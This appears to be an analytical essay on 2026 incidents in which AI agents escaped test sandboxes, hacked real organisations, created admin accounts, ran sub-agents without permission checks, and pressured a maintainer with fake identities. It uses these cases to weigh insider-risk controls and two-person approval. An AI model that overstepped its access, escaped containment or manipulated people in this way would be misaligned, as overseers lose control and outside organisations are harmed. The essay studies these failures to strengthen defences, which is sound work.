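The team that noticed the activity in late May already knew the two most important facts, that agents were communicating and that some were online without permission. The responders on June 27 also knew about the message board. Yet OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know that the board existed or how much the communication between agents mattered. The people who repaired Artifactory may therefore have lacked information that their colleagues had known for more than five weeks.

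The June 27 advice came less than a day after agents gained administrator control, which responders apparently did not discover until July 5. The test, ExploitGym, asks agents to exploit software vulnerabilities, so scanning and probing may have looked like normal test behavior. But the responders had also seen agents using a service outside the exercise to move through the network. That was a good reason to stop, especially since pausing one evaluation would have disrupted OpenAI little compared with what followed.

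The decision to resume on July 7 is harder to defend. By then, OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a shared service. It had fixed the flaws it knew about, but agents in the tests could still reach Artifactory, and Artifactory could still reach the internet. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again. OpenAI now plans to clarify who decides to pause affected work and who approves resuming it, so these responsibilities were probably not clear enough in July.

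Between July 11 and 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The July 19 alert concerned separate attacks by agents on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the breach until July 20. Agents had an unapproved route to the internet for about 40 days before the repair and another 12 days after it.

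Those figures count from the agents' first known use of the route. The flaws in Artifactory were presumably there earlier, but a flaw that no available model can find adds nothing to a model's effective access. Running a more capable model in the same environment can therefore expand access even if no setting changes. So whoever decides which model runs where has some control over its access, perhaps without realising it. The model behind most of the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Some of that training took place while the message board and the route to the internet were open.

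Agents also left behind access that later agents could use. On July 19, a different internal model found key material left over from earlier agents' activity and used it to make itself an administrator. No employee had given it that access, and it didn't have to repeat the original attack. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Administrators can generally grant access to others.

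Independent researchers have checked the agents' behaviour but not the staff's decisions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days working at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and around 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and the earlier incidents during training. Only OpenAI has therefore described what employees knew in May and June and why they let the work continue. Its account includes several facts that embarrass the company, which makes it somewhat easier to believe.

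### Meta's misconfigured sandbox

Much less is public about Meta's case. Mann first reported it in August 2026 in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, for the technology news site The Information. Unnamed sources said that a sandbox setup error had let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and that the model had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service, but according to the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page, Meta had not publicly confirmed which one.

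Meta was also a customer of Irregular. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Meta meant its model to attack a fictitious company inside a test environment, but the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name. In a Reuters story carried by The News, Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Meta's case therefore looks like the same failure at another customer, so it adds little independent evidence about how often labs misconfigure their sandboxes.

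Irregular could have known about the connection, and Meta learned of the incident from Irregular, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Meta's initial statement didn't say when the test took place or how long the gap lasted. If the cause was the same, the gap probably overlapped with the one in Anthropic's tests. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said she was "taken aback" by how long the labs had taken to notice and by the lack of real-time monitoring (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

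US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on August 7 to question Meta's containment and how it authorises weaker safeguards during tests. The internet access was accidental, but a lab that tests a model without its usual safeguards has deliberately removed some of the protections that would limit the damage from such an accident.

A single supplier exposed several competing labs to the same fault. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had also attacked a real website during one of Irregular's tests, and that Irregular told it about this on July 29. Irregular declined to give details when asked whether other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Labs don't always volunteer this information either, so the known cases are probably an undercount. Willison (2026) relays a Wall Street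 Journal report that Google had known since July of three intrusions by its own models and disclosed them only when the newspaper asked. Google said that its models had done no harm and had stopped when they found that their targets were real.

### A test with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, saw similar behaviour in July 2026 from agents it had deliberately given open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, across seven models, of a cybersecurity challenge in which the agents were supposed to attack a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. It had also switched off the labs' cyber classifiers.

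In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, across 9 of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access for one purpose, but they could use the connection for many others. Cowork's list of approved addresses had the same weakness. According to OpenAI's account of the test, the prompt listed the simulated networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not, but it didn't explain how they could use the internet. An agent could follow the network rules and still do something AISI would not have approved.

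AISI's staff at least knew that the connection was open. The behaviour began on July 25, and on July 28 their general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They ended every run within an hour of the alert. The three-day gap was short compared with those at Irregular and OpenAI, but AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, which could have caught the behaviour sooner.

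AISI also says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Again, a more capable model could do more with the same permission. An approval of internet access should specify which models it covers, so that a stronger model requires a new decision.

### Configuration failure or model behaviour

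In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, meaning that the test set-up was more to blame than the model's aims and conduct. Its models had been told to attack systems, and they used an open connection after being assured that none existed. Irregular goes further and argues that the incident isn't evidence of anything notable about any particular model, because the real company's defences were poor and most frontier models could have broken in.

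Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In September, however, it withdrew its earlier explanation that Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were simulated, saying it shouldn't have made such a strong claim based only on Claude's written reasoning. It now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

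The best evidence for this comes from reruns. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited what it saw to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. A false statement in the prompt can't fully explain these results. The research model that had stopped by itself continued the attack in most of its reruns, which makes its original decision to stop less reassuring.

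Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, recognising that the company was real but assuming it was a legitimate target because the exercise network could reach it and the name matched. Zhou and Zhang warn about this mistake of treating an available tool as an authorised one. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer rules might therefore have prevented some of the harm in that case, even with the connection open.

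Anthropic also built a simulated test that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Because the rates differed so much in the same test, the situation can't be the whole explanation. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may be a poor guide to what they would do on the real internet.

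Configuration alone is a less convincing explanation at OpenAI, because the agents had to break through controls to get out. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned but describes the circumstances as rare. Some of its test tasks appear to have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the system prompt and surrounding software it uses in its public products. The choices staff make when they set up a test therefore partly determine what looks like a model's character.

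Charnock and colleagues read the incidents mainly as weaknesses in the labs' monitoring and containment. The researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. AISI's test partly supports this view, because the agents misbehaved with access they were meant to have, although errors in some prompts had made legitimate solutions look impossible. On the narrower question of who expanded a model's access, misconfiguration explains more of what happened at Irregular, where people left the connection open and the models used it. At OpenAI the agents expanded their own access, but employees had issued the shared credential, let a suspicious run continue and restarted the tests.

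Staff at both labs had also chosen to run these tests without the safeguards on their public products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it reported in July, and OpenAI found that its automatic review of agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions it tested. Removing the safeguards was defensible, since the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without restrictions. But it made the safety of everyone outside the test depend heavily on the network settings, which nobody had properly checked in Irregular's case.

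## Careless and malicious insiders

Irregular's engineers apparently didn't know that their test machines were online. People can also expand a model's access with permissions their employer gave them on purpose. Security specialists use the word "insider" for anyone with authorised access, including a contractor, who could misuse it or make a damaging mistake, so nearly everyone who works at an AI lab is an insider.

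A careless insider does harm without meaning to, and a malicious one does it deliberately. An impersonated insider may have done nothing wrong, because someone else is using their credentials. All three can appear in the lab's logs under the same account name, so an investigator often can't tell them apart from the logs alone. One can also lead to another. In Anthropic's security exercise of February 2026, an insider carelessly started Claude Code with harmful instructions, and the agent sent out cloud credentials that a real attacker could have used to impersonate that insider.

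Agents make impersonation harder to define. When an agent runs under a researcher's credentials, the lab has usually allowed it to, so nobody has stolen the credentials. But the agent's actions still appear in the record under the name of the researcher, who may not have known what it was doing.

### What collections of insider cases show

Most of the systematic research comes from the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University, which began studying insider computer crime with the US Secret Service in the early 2000s. *Illicit Cyber Activity in the Banking and Finance Sector* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) examined 23 incidents at financial firms. *Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 acts of sabotage. The offenders had little in common. Most of those at the financial firms used simple commands that their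 jobs allowed. Most of the saboteurs had administrator or other privileged access when they were hired, but fewer than half still had authorised access when they attacked. Most broke into other people's accounts, used shared ones, or created accounts their employer didn't know about.

The hidden accounts are the most relevant finding for AI labs, because creating one uses the right to grant access. Someone who holds that right for a week can leave behind access that lasts for years. OpenAI's responders faced much the same problem in July 2026, when they had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents, rather than an angry employee, had created.

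*The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Trzeciak, 2012) draws on more than 700 cases and sorts most of them into sabotage, theft of intellectual property and fraud. The saboteurs were typically technical staff with a grievance, such as a dismissal. The people who stole intellectual property were often scientists, engineers or salespeople who, shortly before leaving for another job, took material they had worked on. An employee who secretly expands a model's permissions or affordances doesn't fit these categories very well. They may not steal or damage anything, and the people harmed may be outside the company, as they were when models attacked real organisations in 2026.

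A lab can't use these numbers to estimate its own chance of an incident. The studies cover only cases that came to light through investigations, court records or the press, so they mostly omit companies that dealt with an insider quietly or never noticed one. They also don't count people with similar access who did no harm. Most of the saboteurs had worried their colleagues beforehand, but nobody counted the employees at the same companies who worried their colleagues and never sabotaged anything. Without that number, a manager can't tell how concerned to be about an employee who worries colleagues. Criminal cases also leave out most careless insiders, because carelessness is rarely a crime.

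*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), written mainly with nuclear facilities in mind, draws ten lessons from hand-picked failures rather than a sample, including the murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by two of her own bodyguards. Bunn and Sagan report that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. The share of nuclear workers who steal can't be inferred from this, but it is presumably tiny.

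Most of Bunn and Sagan's lessons warn against comfortable assumptions that managers tend to make: that serious insider problems happen elsewhere, that background checks will catch dangerous people, and that staff follow security rules even when the rules slow them down. They also warn against worrying only about deliberate malice. A few well-chosen disasters can disprove the claim that something could never happen at a serious organisation, but they are a poor basis for dividing a security budget.

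### An unlogged employee on a sensitive cluster

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, describes the best-documented case of an employee at an AI lab carelessly expanding a model's permissions. The following sequence of events comes from ai.rud.is. The employee, whose use of AI was neither logged nor covered by Anthropic's automated offline monitoring, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. The agent followed old instructions that nobody had revisited and started sub-agents with a setting that skips permission checks. The sub-agents were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs (programs that people were running on the cluster).

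The agents gained access to a sensitive cluster because an employee started them there, and the sub-agents lacked a safeguard that would otherwise have applied. Nobody seems to have decided to run unrestricted, unmonitored agents on that cluster. Someone had left the employee out of the logging, someone had written instructions that may have been harmless at the time, and the employee had chosen the cluster and left the task open. Each choice could have looked reasonable by itself. Hardy's compiler went wrong in much the same way, when a later change made old code dangerous.

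Anthropic thinks the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. Anthropic can't confirm this because the agents ran unmonitored, so there is no monitoring record, which would have been the best evidence of what they were trying to do. The same lack of monitoring would have helped an employee hide a deliberate deletion.

Staff found out about the agents only because jobs disappeared. Similarly, in the CERT sabotage cases, most employers noticed an attack only after a system behaved oddly or stopped working. A sub-agent that read confidential files or copied a credential without breaking anything might have gone unnoticed.

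Anthropic says controls it has since added would very likely have blocked the sub-agents from skipping permission checks. When it published the report, its offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of the most sensitive clusters. By August 31, Anthropic had extended the monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These controls should help with careless employees, but they may do little against a malicious one who can switch them off.

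The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sees the incident as one of a large class of mistakes, each unlikely on its own, at least one of which is bound to happen. thezvi also objects that Anthropic's main threat model covers intentional harm by an AI but not honest mistakes. If Anthropic is right about what the sub-agent was trying to do, the deletion falls outside the argument behind the company's risk rating for misaligned models. That may be a reasonable way to define misalignment, but a company deciding how much access to give an agent has to count both intentional and accidental harm.

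### Contractors with an API key

Anthropic also buys human feedback from outside companies, whose workers rate and converse with its models. After an outside tip in April 2026, it discovered that a few of these contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used the key for work nobody had assigned them. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. The contractors didn't reach model weights or customer data.

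The key changed who could use the models but, as far as the published accounts show, didn't give the models any new access. The contractors were malicious insiders in the sense used here because they deliberately went beyond what the company had approved. Their purpose isn't public and may have been just curiosity. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. thezvi agrees that biological weapons are an unlikely motive and would worry most about distillation, in which someone uses one model's answers to train another.

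Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* probably describes the same event. Anthropic said at that stage that it had no evidence the access extended beyond the vendor's system. The 90-minute response was impressive, but it began only when someone outside the company spoke up.

On this route, Mythos Preview ran without the classifiers that are supposed to block help with biological weapons. A setting intended for internal use, not the contractors, had switched them off for all of Anthropic's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, the eleven-month gap that the company disclosed in August. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. The vendors that employed them had vetted them, but Anthropic had not. Many of these vendors could not have screened out someone who wanted to build such weapons, and Anthropic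 thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one of them before April 2026.

One setting in effect treated 50,000 outside workers as trusted employees and stopped the system from recording exchanges that the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later had a model search every human message from the period. Staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that came neither from its own teams nor from people deliberately testing the safeguards, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring about this gap, but Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems exist undetected in its other systems.

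A more determined insider would be harder to stop. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed its current protections for model weights to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but explicitly not sophisticated insiders. It says no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of protecting against them. The contractors who took the API key wouldn't have needed that sophistication, since they used a flaw in an ordinary data platform.

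### Amazon's Kiro agent

A dispute at Amazon shows how hard it can be to divide the blame between an agent and the person who started it. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had interrupted an Amazon cloud service for 13 hours in December 2025. Engineers had let the agent make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

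Amazon replied that this was user error. It said someone had misconfigured a role, a bundle of permissions attached to an account, so the engineer had broader permissions than expected. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon also said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and that the interruption affected only one service, which tracks cloud costs, in one region. It has since required peer review for access to production systems.

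The two accounts are compatible. Amazon is right that a person with that role could also have deleted the environment, but the role only explains why Kiro was able to delete it, not why it did. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to stress the engineer's mistake over the agent's judgement.

An excessive permission can also become more dangerous when an agent inherits it. An engineer may hold a role for years without knowing that it lets them delete an environment, or may know and never consider doing so. An agent looking for the quickest way to complete a task is more likely to find that permission and use it. Companies have tolerated overly broad roles partly because employees leave most of their permissions unused, which is a weaker protection when agents hold the same roles.

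### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, blamed employees for two changes to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. In February 2025, users found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, said that a recently hired employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. The company reversed it.

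In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had bypassed its code review for prompt changes and, in the early hours of May 14, made an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish its system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and staff a monitoring team around the clock. It didn't name the employee or explain the motive. xAI is the only source for this account, and a company in its position would probably rather blame an individual than its own policy.

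Both edits changed how Grok used its existing ability to post replies to a very large audience, without giving it new tools or credentials. The same kind of edit to an internal agent could be far more serious, because the agent may be able to change code or start training runs. Instructions can also change a model's reach indirectly. On Anthropic's cluster, a few old lines of instructions led an agent to start sub-agents without permission checks. A lab leaves a large gap if it reviews changes to permissions but lets any engineer edit its agents' standing instructions.

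| Case | What changed | How it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cluster | The model's reach | Careless: an unlogged employee, an open-ended task and outdated instructions |
| Vendor API key | The model's users | Deliberate misuse by contractors, for an unknown purpose |
| Amazon's Kiro | The model's reach | Careless, by Amazon's account: a role broader than anyone intended |
| Grok, February 2025 | The model's instructions | An employee skipped approval, by xAI's account meaning to help |
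| Grok, May 2025 | The model's instructions | Someone deliberately got around review, for an unknown reason |

None of these cases involves an employee who maliciously expanded a model's reach, but that offers little reassurance. The deliberate acts came to light because Grok's strange answers appeared in public and because an outsider tipped off Anthropic. An employee who quietly gave an internal agent more access might not be discovered in either way. The list also depends on which companies publish their failures. Two of the five cases come from a 186-page report by Anthropic, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's staff are more careless than those of a company that discloses nothing.

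### Whether agents are insiders too

People at AI labs increasingly describe the agents themselves as insiders. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* makes the case for government agencies and contractors, but most of its reasoning applies to labs. The argument has roughly four premises:

1. An insider is someone with authorised access who could use it to do harm, whether or not they mean to.
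2. Agents have authorised access to sensitive systems, and they often have inside knowledge of how those systems work.
3. Agents can do harm with that access, by mistake or in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave them.
4. Existing insider programmes cover people, so they may miss agents that pose the same risk.

Organisations should therefore extend to agents the measures they use for people, such as vetting them before granting access and monitoring them afterwards. Apollo calls the two risks "functionally indistinguishable".

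The first premise is partly a matter of definition. Apollo takes it from US government policy, which covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". This avoids a long argument about whether a model has intentions, since a company can try to prevent deleted jobs without settling whether the sub-agent wanted to delete them.

The second premise is clearly true at the labs, and the cluster incident shows how sensitive the systems can be. For the government, Apollo cites models on classified US military networks and a military AI platform with more than 1.3 million users. The fourth premise depends on the wording of the US rules. Several of them refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so a programme that follows them literally wouldn't cover software. Labs can close this gap more easily because they can write their own rules.

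The third premise needs evidence about behaviour. Apollo mostly cites research settings in which models have blackmailed people, sabotaged work or covertly sought more access, and it acknowledges that such tests don't prove models will behave this way in practice. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own simulated audits. The researchers deliberately searched for interesting failures, so the rates they report are only rough guides. The CERT collections have a similar problem, because people went looking for failures there too.

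Milder evidence also comes from real work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the cyber incidents it disclosed in the summer. Claude's actions look more like those of an employee who cuts corners than those of a spy, but they are enough to support the third premise because it doesn't require malice.

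So agents fit the definition of an insider, but it is less clear that the risks are the same or that the same defences will work.

#### Numbers and speed

Employers usually rely on people to oversee insiders. Managers know their staff, colleagues review one another's work, and security teams investigate anything strange. A company has too many customers to watch this way, so it gives them narrow access and relies on automated rules. Agents are hard to manage in either way because they need the broad access of an employee and can be nearly as numerous as customers.

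Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August 2026 agents worked six hours in interactive sessions for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Insider programmes depend on informal supervision by colleagues, who can't provide it if they can't keep up with what the agents do.

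Agents also work too quickly for many of the usual precautions. Before publishing its August report, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and its codebase, and asked it to check a draft for omissions and misleading claims. The Next Web reports that the model finished in 24 minutes. A human reviewer with that much access would probably have taken days. In many of the CERT sabotage cases, colleagues had weeks or months to notice that something was wrong, but an agent may do its damage within a few hours.

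#### Shared dispositions

Two employees with the same job can have different characters, so vetting one reveals little about the other. Thousands of agents, however, may be copies of a single model, so a lab can learn something about all of them by testing that model thoroughly. This is an advantage over vetting people, but if the tests miss a bad tendency, every copy has it. Around 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. 700 employees of one company would be unlikely to do the same within a few days, even under a bad manager.

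Such tendencies can differ sharply between models. In Anthropic's simulated test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions far more often than two newer models did. Replacing one model with another can therefore change behaviour across a lab's agents in a day, faster than any employer could change its workforce. The new model may behave worse than the old one, so it needs its own vetting even if it takes over the same job and permissions.

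#### No fear of punishment

Employers deter human insiders with the threat of dismissal, prosecution and disgrace. An AI agent has no salary or freedom to lose. A lab can shut it down or retrain the model, but there is little reason to think this prospect restrains an agent during a task. If a model did act to avoid retraining, it might hide its behaviour instead of improving it.

A human insider caught trying something forbidden rarely gets a second chance, which deters insiders and also limits how much they can learn about a company's defences by testing them. When a lab catches an AI agent, it will usually end that run and start others from the same model. Unless the lab retrains the model or fixes the weakness, the next agent can try again.

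Agents also lack most of the motives and warning signs in the CERT cases, such as resentment over a missed promotion, debts or plans to join a competitor. A lab that copied a human insider programme too closely would spend its effort looking for the wrong things. Alarms based on staff behaviour remain useful for monitoring the people who start agents, but alarms for the agents themselves need to work differently.

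Labs can also examine a model in ways no employer can examine a person. They can read much of its written reasoning, run it through thousands of situations, and restart it from just before it misbehaved to see what changes its decision. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 after the July incidents and learned that its first explanation had been too generous. Apollo relies on these strengths in recommending that organisations test each model against the specific access it will have, monitor it continuously, and withdraw that access if certain behaviour appears.

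The comparison with insiders is therefore much more useful for deciding what an agent may access than for predicting when it will misbehave. Least privilege, separate identities and limits on standing access make sense for anyone who could do damage, whatever their motives.

The comparison could also make it too easy to excuse people. The agent that deleted the jobs on Anthropic's cluster may have been an insider, but the employee who put it there was one too, as were the people who didn't log that employee's involvement and left the old instructions in place. Someone at the lab should be able to answer for the access an agent receives, since the agent can't, and the lab needs to know who that person is before anything goes wrong.

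## Two-person approval

The simplest way to establish who is responsible for an agent's access is to require someone to approve it first. For the most sensitive access, a lab can use a two-person rule, which requires at least two authorised people to approve an action before it happens. This prevents a careless engineer, a malicious one, or a thief with one stolen password from expanding an agent's access alone.

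The US military developed the rule for nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and two officers must turn their keys together to launch a Minuteman missile. The key switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second person who can't recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure adds very little protection, and the military's definition requires both people to be able to do so.

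Businesses had long used a related idea against fraud. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, described how a company has different people order goods, record their arrival, record the invoice and authorise payment, so an employee who invents an order can't also confirm that the goods arrived. Clark and Wilson called this separation of duty and applied it to computers with a rule that whoever certifies a program and decides who may use it must not be able to run it.

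NIST's catalogue of security controls includes "dual authorization", under which a system executes certain privileged commands only after two authorised people approve them. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

The US National Security Agency decided to introduce a two-person rule for its system administrators after Edward Snowden, a contractor in that role, leaked a large number of classified documents in 2013. Keith Alexander, then the agency's director, told Congress about the rule that June, and said in August that the agency was also cutting the number of administrators by about 90%. In 2018 its inspector general reported that the agency had not properly implemented two-person access to its data centres and equipment rooms.

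### How the rule differs from similar checks

Separation of duties assigns parts of a process to different people, whereas a two-person rule requires two people to agree to the same act. Suppose researchers at a lab can ask for network access, but only infrastructure engineers can change the network. The duties are separate, but if the engineers make whatever change a researcher asks for, nobody has judged whether the change is wise.

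Code review comes closer to two-person approval. At most software companies, a colleague must approve each code change before it is merged, so if the network policy is a file in the repository, this review can serve as the second approval. But reviewers mostly check whether a change works. A reviewer could correctly find no errors in a one-line edit without asking whether any agent should have the connection it opens. Many expansions also never go through a repository, such as when an engineer starts an agent with their own credentials.

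When an agent proposes an action and a user clicks "approve", only one accountable person is involved, so the approval doesn't satisfy a two-person rule. The user is usually also the person who wants the task finished. If the agent runs under the user's credentials, the user is in effect authorising themselves.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an engineer has an agent repairing a data pipeline, and the agent needs to download packages from a public software registry. A well-designed system might handle the request like this:

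1. The engineer fills in a request that names the agent, the model it runs on, the address it needs to reach and what it may do there, which in this case is download but not upload. The engineer also gives a reason and an expiry time of six o'clock that evening.
2. The system checks whether the lab's policy allows such a request at all. If it doesn't, the request fails here, whoever supports it.
3. The system sends the request to an approver outside the engineer's team. The approver considers what else the connection would make possible, including whether the registry accepts uploads, whether other agents could use the same route and whether an internal copy of the packages would do. The approver then signs in with a physical security key that no agent can use, and agrees.
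4. The system checks that nothing in the request has changed since the approver read it, and opens the connection. The engineer never gets permission to edit the network policy.
5. At six o'clock, the system closes the connection and cancels any credential it issued for it. If the agent hasn't finished, the engineer has to ask again.

The fourth step protects the approver's decision. An engineer who could edit the network policy, even for an afternoon, could open any connection. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on agents, teaches that an approval should cover "one exact effect" and never a goal. In the lecture's design, the system computes a digest of the request, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the content. Just before acting, the system computes the digest again and refuses if the two differ. The approval works only once, and in the example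 it lapses after 15 minutes.

The digest covers only the request, so this check misses later changes to the systems the request refers to. If the registry's owner adds an upload function after approval, the request still matches its digest, but the connection now allows more than the approver agreed to. An expiry time is the main protection against such changes, which is one reason to keep it short.

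OpenAI adopted a stricter version of the second step after the attack on Hugging Face. Technical controls now block its high-risk research workloads from direct or indirect internet access, and these workloads can use only a service that holds stored copies of web content. OpenAI decides case by case whether other research workloads can fetch live pages through that service. It also added controls to stop a workload from changing its own network boundaries, so that an agent can't carry out the fourth step itself.

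### Which expansions need two people

A lab can't run this procedure for everything. If each of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents needed one approval a day, and a careful approver spent five minutes on each, the company would need more than 300 full-time approvers.

UT Austin sorts actions by how much they affect other people and how easily someone can reverse them. Reading files and making local edits need no approval, sending an email or deploying software needs one person's approval, and deleting data or replacing a system's master key needs two people's. When someone expands an agent's access, it also matters whether the new access can lead to more. The table below applies both tests to a lab.

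| Expansion | Reasonable control |
|---|---|
| Reading more of the same project's logs | Automatic, with an expiry time |
| More computing time within a team's budget | Automatic, up to a limit |
| Writing to a service that other agents use | Approval by the service's owner |
| Internet access for an agent in a hacking test | Two people, one from outside the team |
| Switching off a monitor or classifier for an agent with tools | Two people, one from outside the team |
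| Access to model weights | Two people, one from outside the team |
| The right to grant access, or to change who can approve it | Two people, neither from the team that benefits |

The third row is the hardest to classify. Before May 2026, few people at OpenAI would have thought write access to a package service needed a second approver. It looked like a convenience, but it let agents communicate and share stolen credentials. A lab that required two approvals for every such convenience would soon overwhelm its approvers, so the service's owner is probably the right person to ask, provided they know agents will use it.

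The last row covers the approval system itself. If one engineer can add names to the list of approvers, they can add a friend or an account they control, so the protections in every other row depend on that engineer's honesty.

Two-person approval works only where access is closed by default, so that someone has to request it and it can't be left open by oversight. Irregular's test machines were online from the start, so no one had to ask for a connection and the rule would never have applied.

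### How much a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad requests and judge independently, the chance that both miss a given bad request is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Adding the second reviewer therefore cuts the number of bad requests that get through by 90%.

If the second reviewer defers to the first half the time, the protection is much weaker. The first reviewer still misses 10% of bad requests. The second approves half of those without looking and misses 10% of the rest, so both reviewers miss 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 5.5%, of bad requests. That is more than five times the 1% that two independent reviewers would miss. If the second reviewer defers 90% of the time, both miss 9.1%, which is only slightly better than the 10% that one reviewer would miss alone.

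A single reviewer who misses only 5% would do slightly better than the pair who miss 5.5%, and take half the staff time. So before adding a second reviewer, a lab might do better to give the first reviewer more time or a clearer description of what the new access would allow.

A lab can reduce deference by hiding the first reviewer's decision until the second has decided, but shared ignorance is harder to fix. If a request describes a package service without mentioning that agents can also write to it, two careful reviewers may both approve it because neither knows about the write access. As with deference, their errors are correlated, so the second approval adds less protection than an independent one would.

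In many systems, the two people are the engineer who makes the request and one approver. The engineer's own care offers some protection against mistakes, but it doesn't help if the engineer is malicious. In that case, only the approver is really reviewing the request, and the chance of a miss is 10% instead of 1%. Getting down to 1% would take two independent approvers besides the engineer.

A dishonest engineer could also resubmit a rejected request to new approvers until one accepts it. If each approver doesn't know about the earlier rejections and wrongly approves 10% of bad requests, the chance that at least one of five approves is about 41%. A rejection should therefore stay attached to the request, and the system should choose the approver.

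### AccessManager and Anthropic's two-party control

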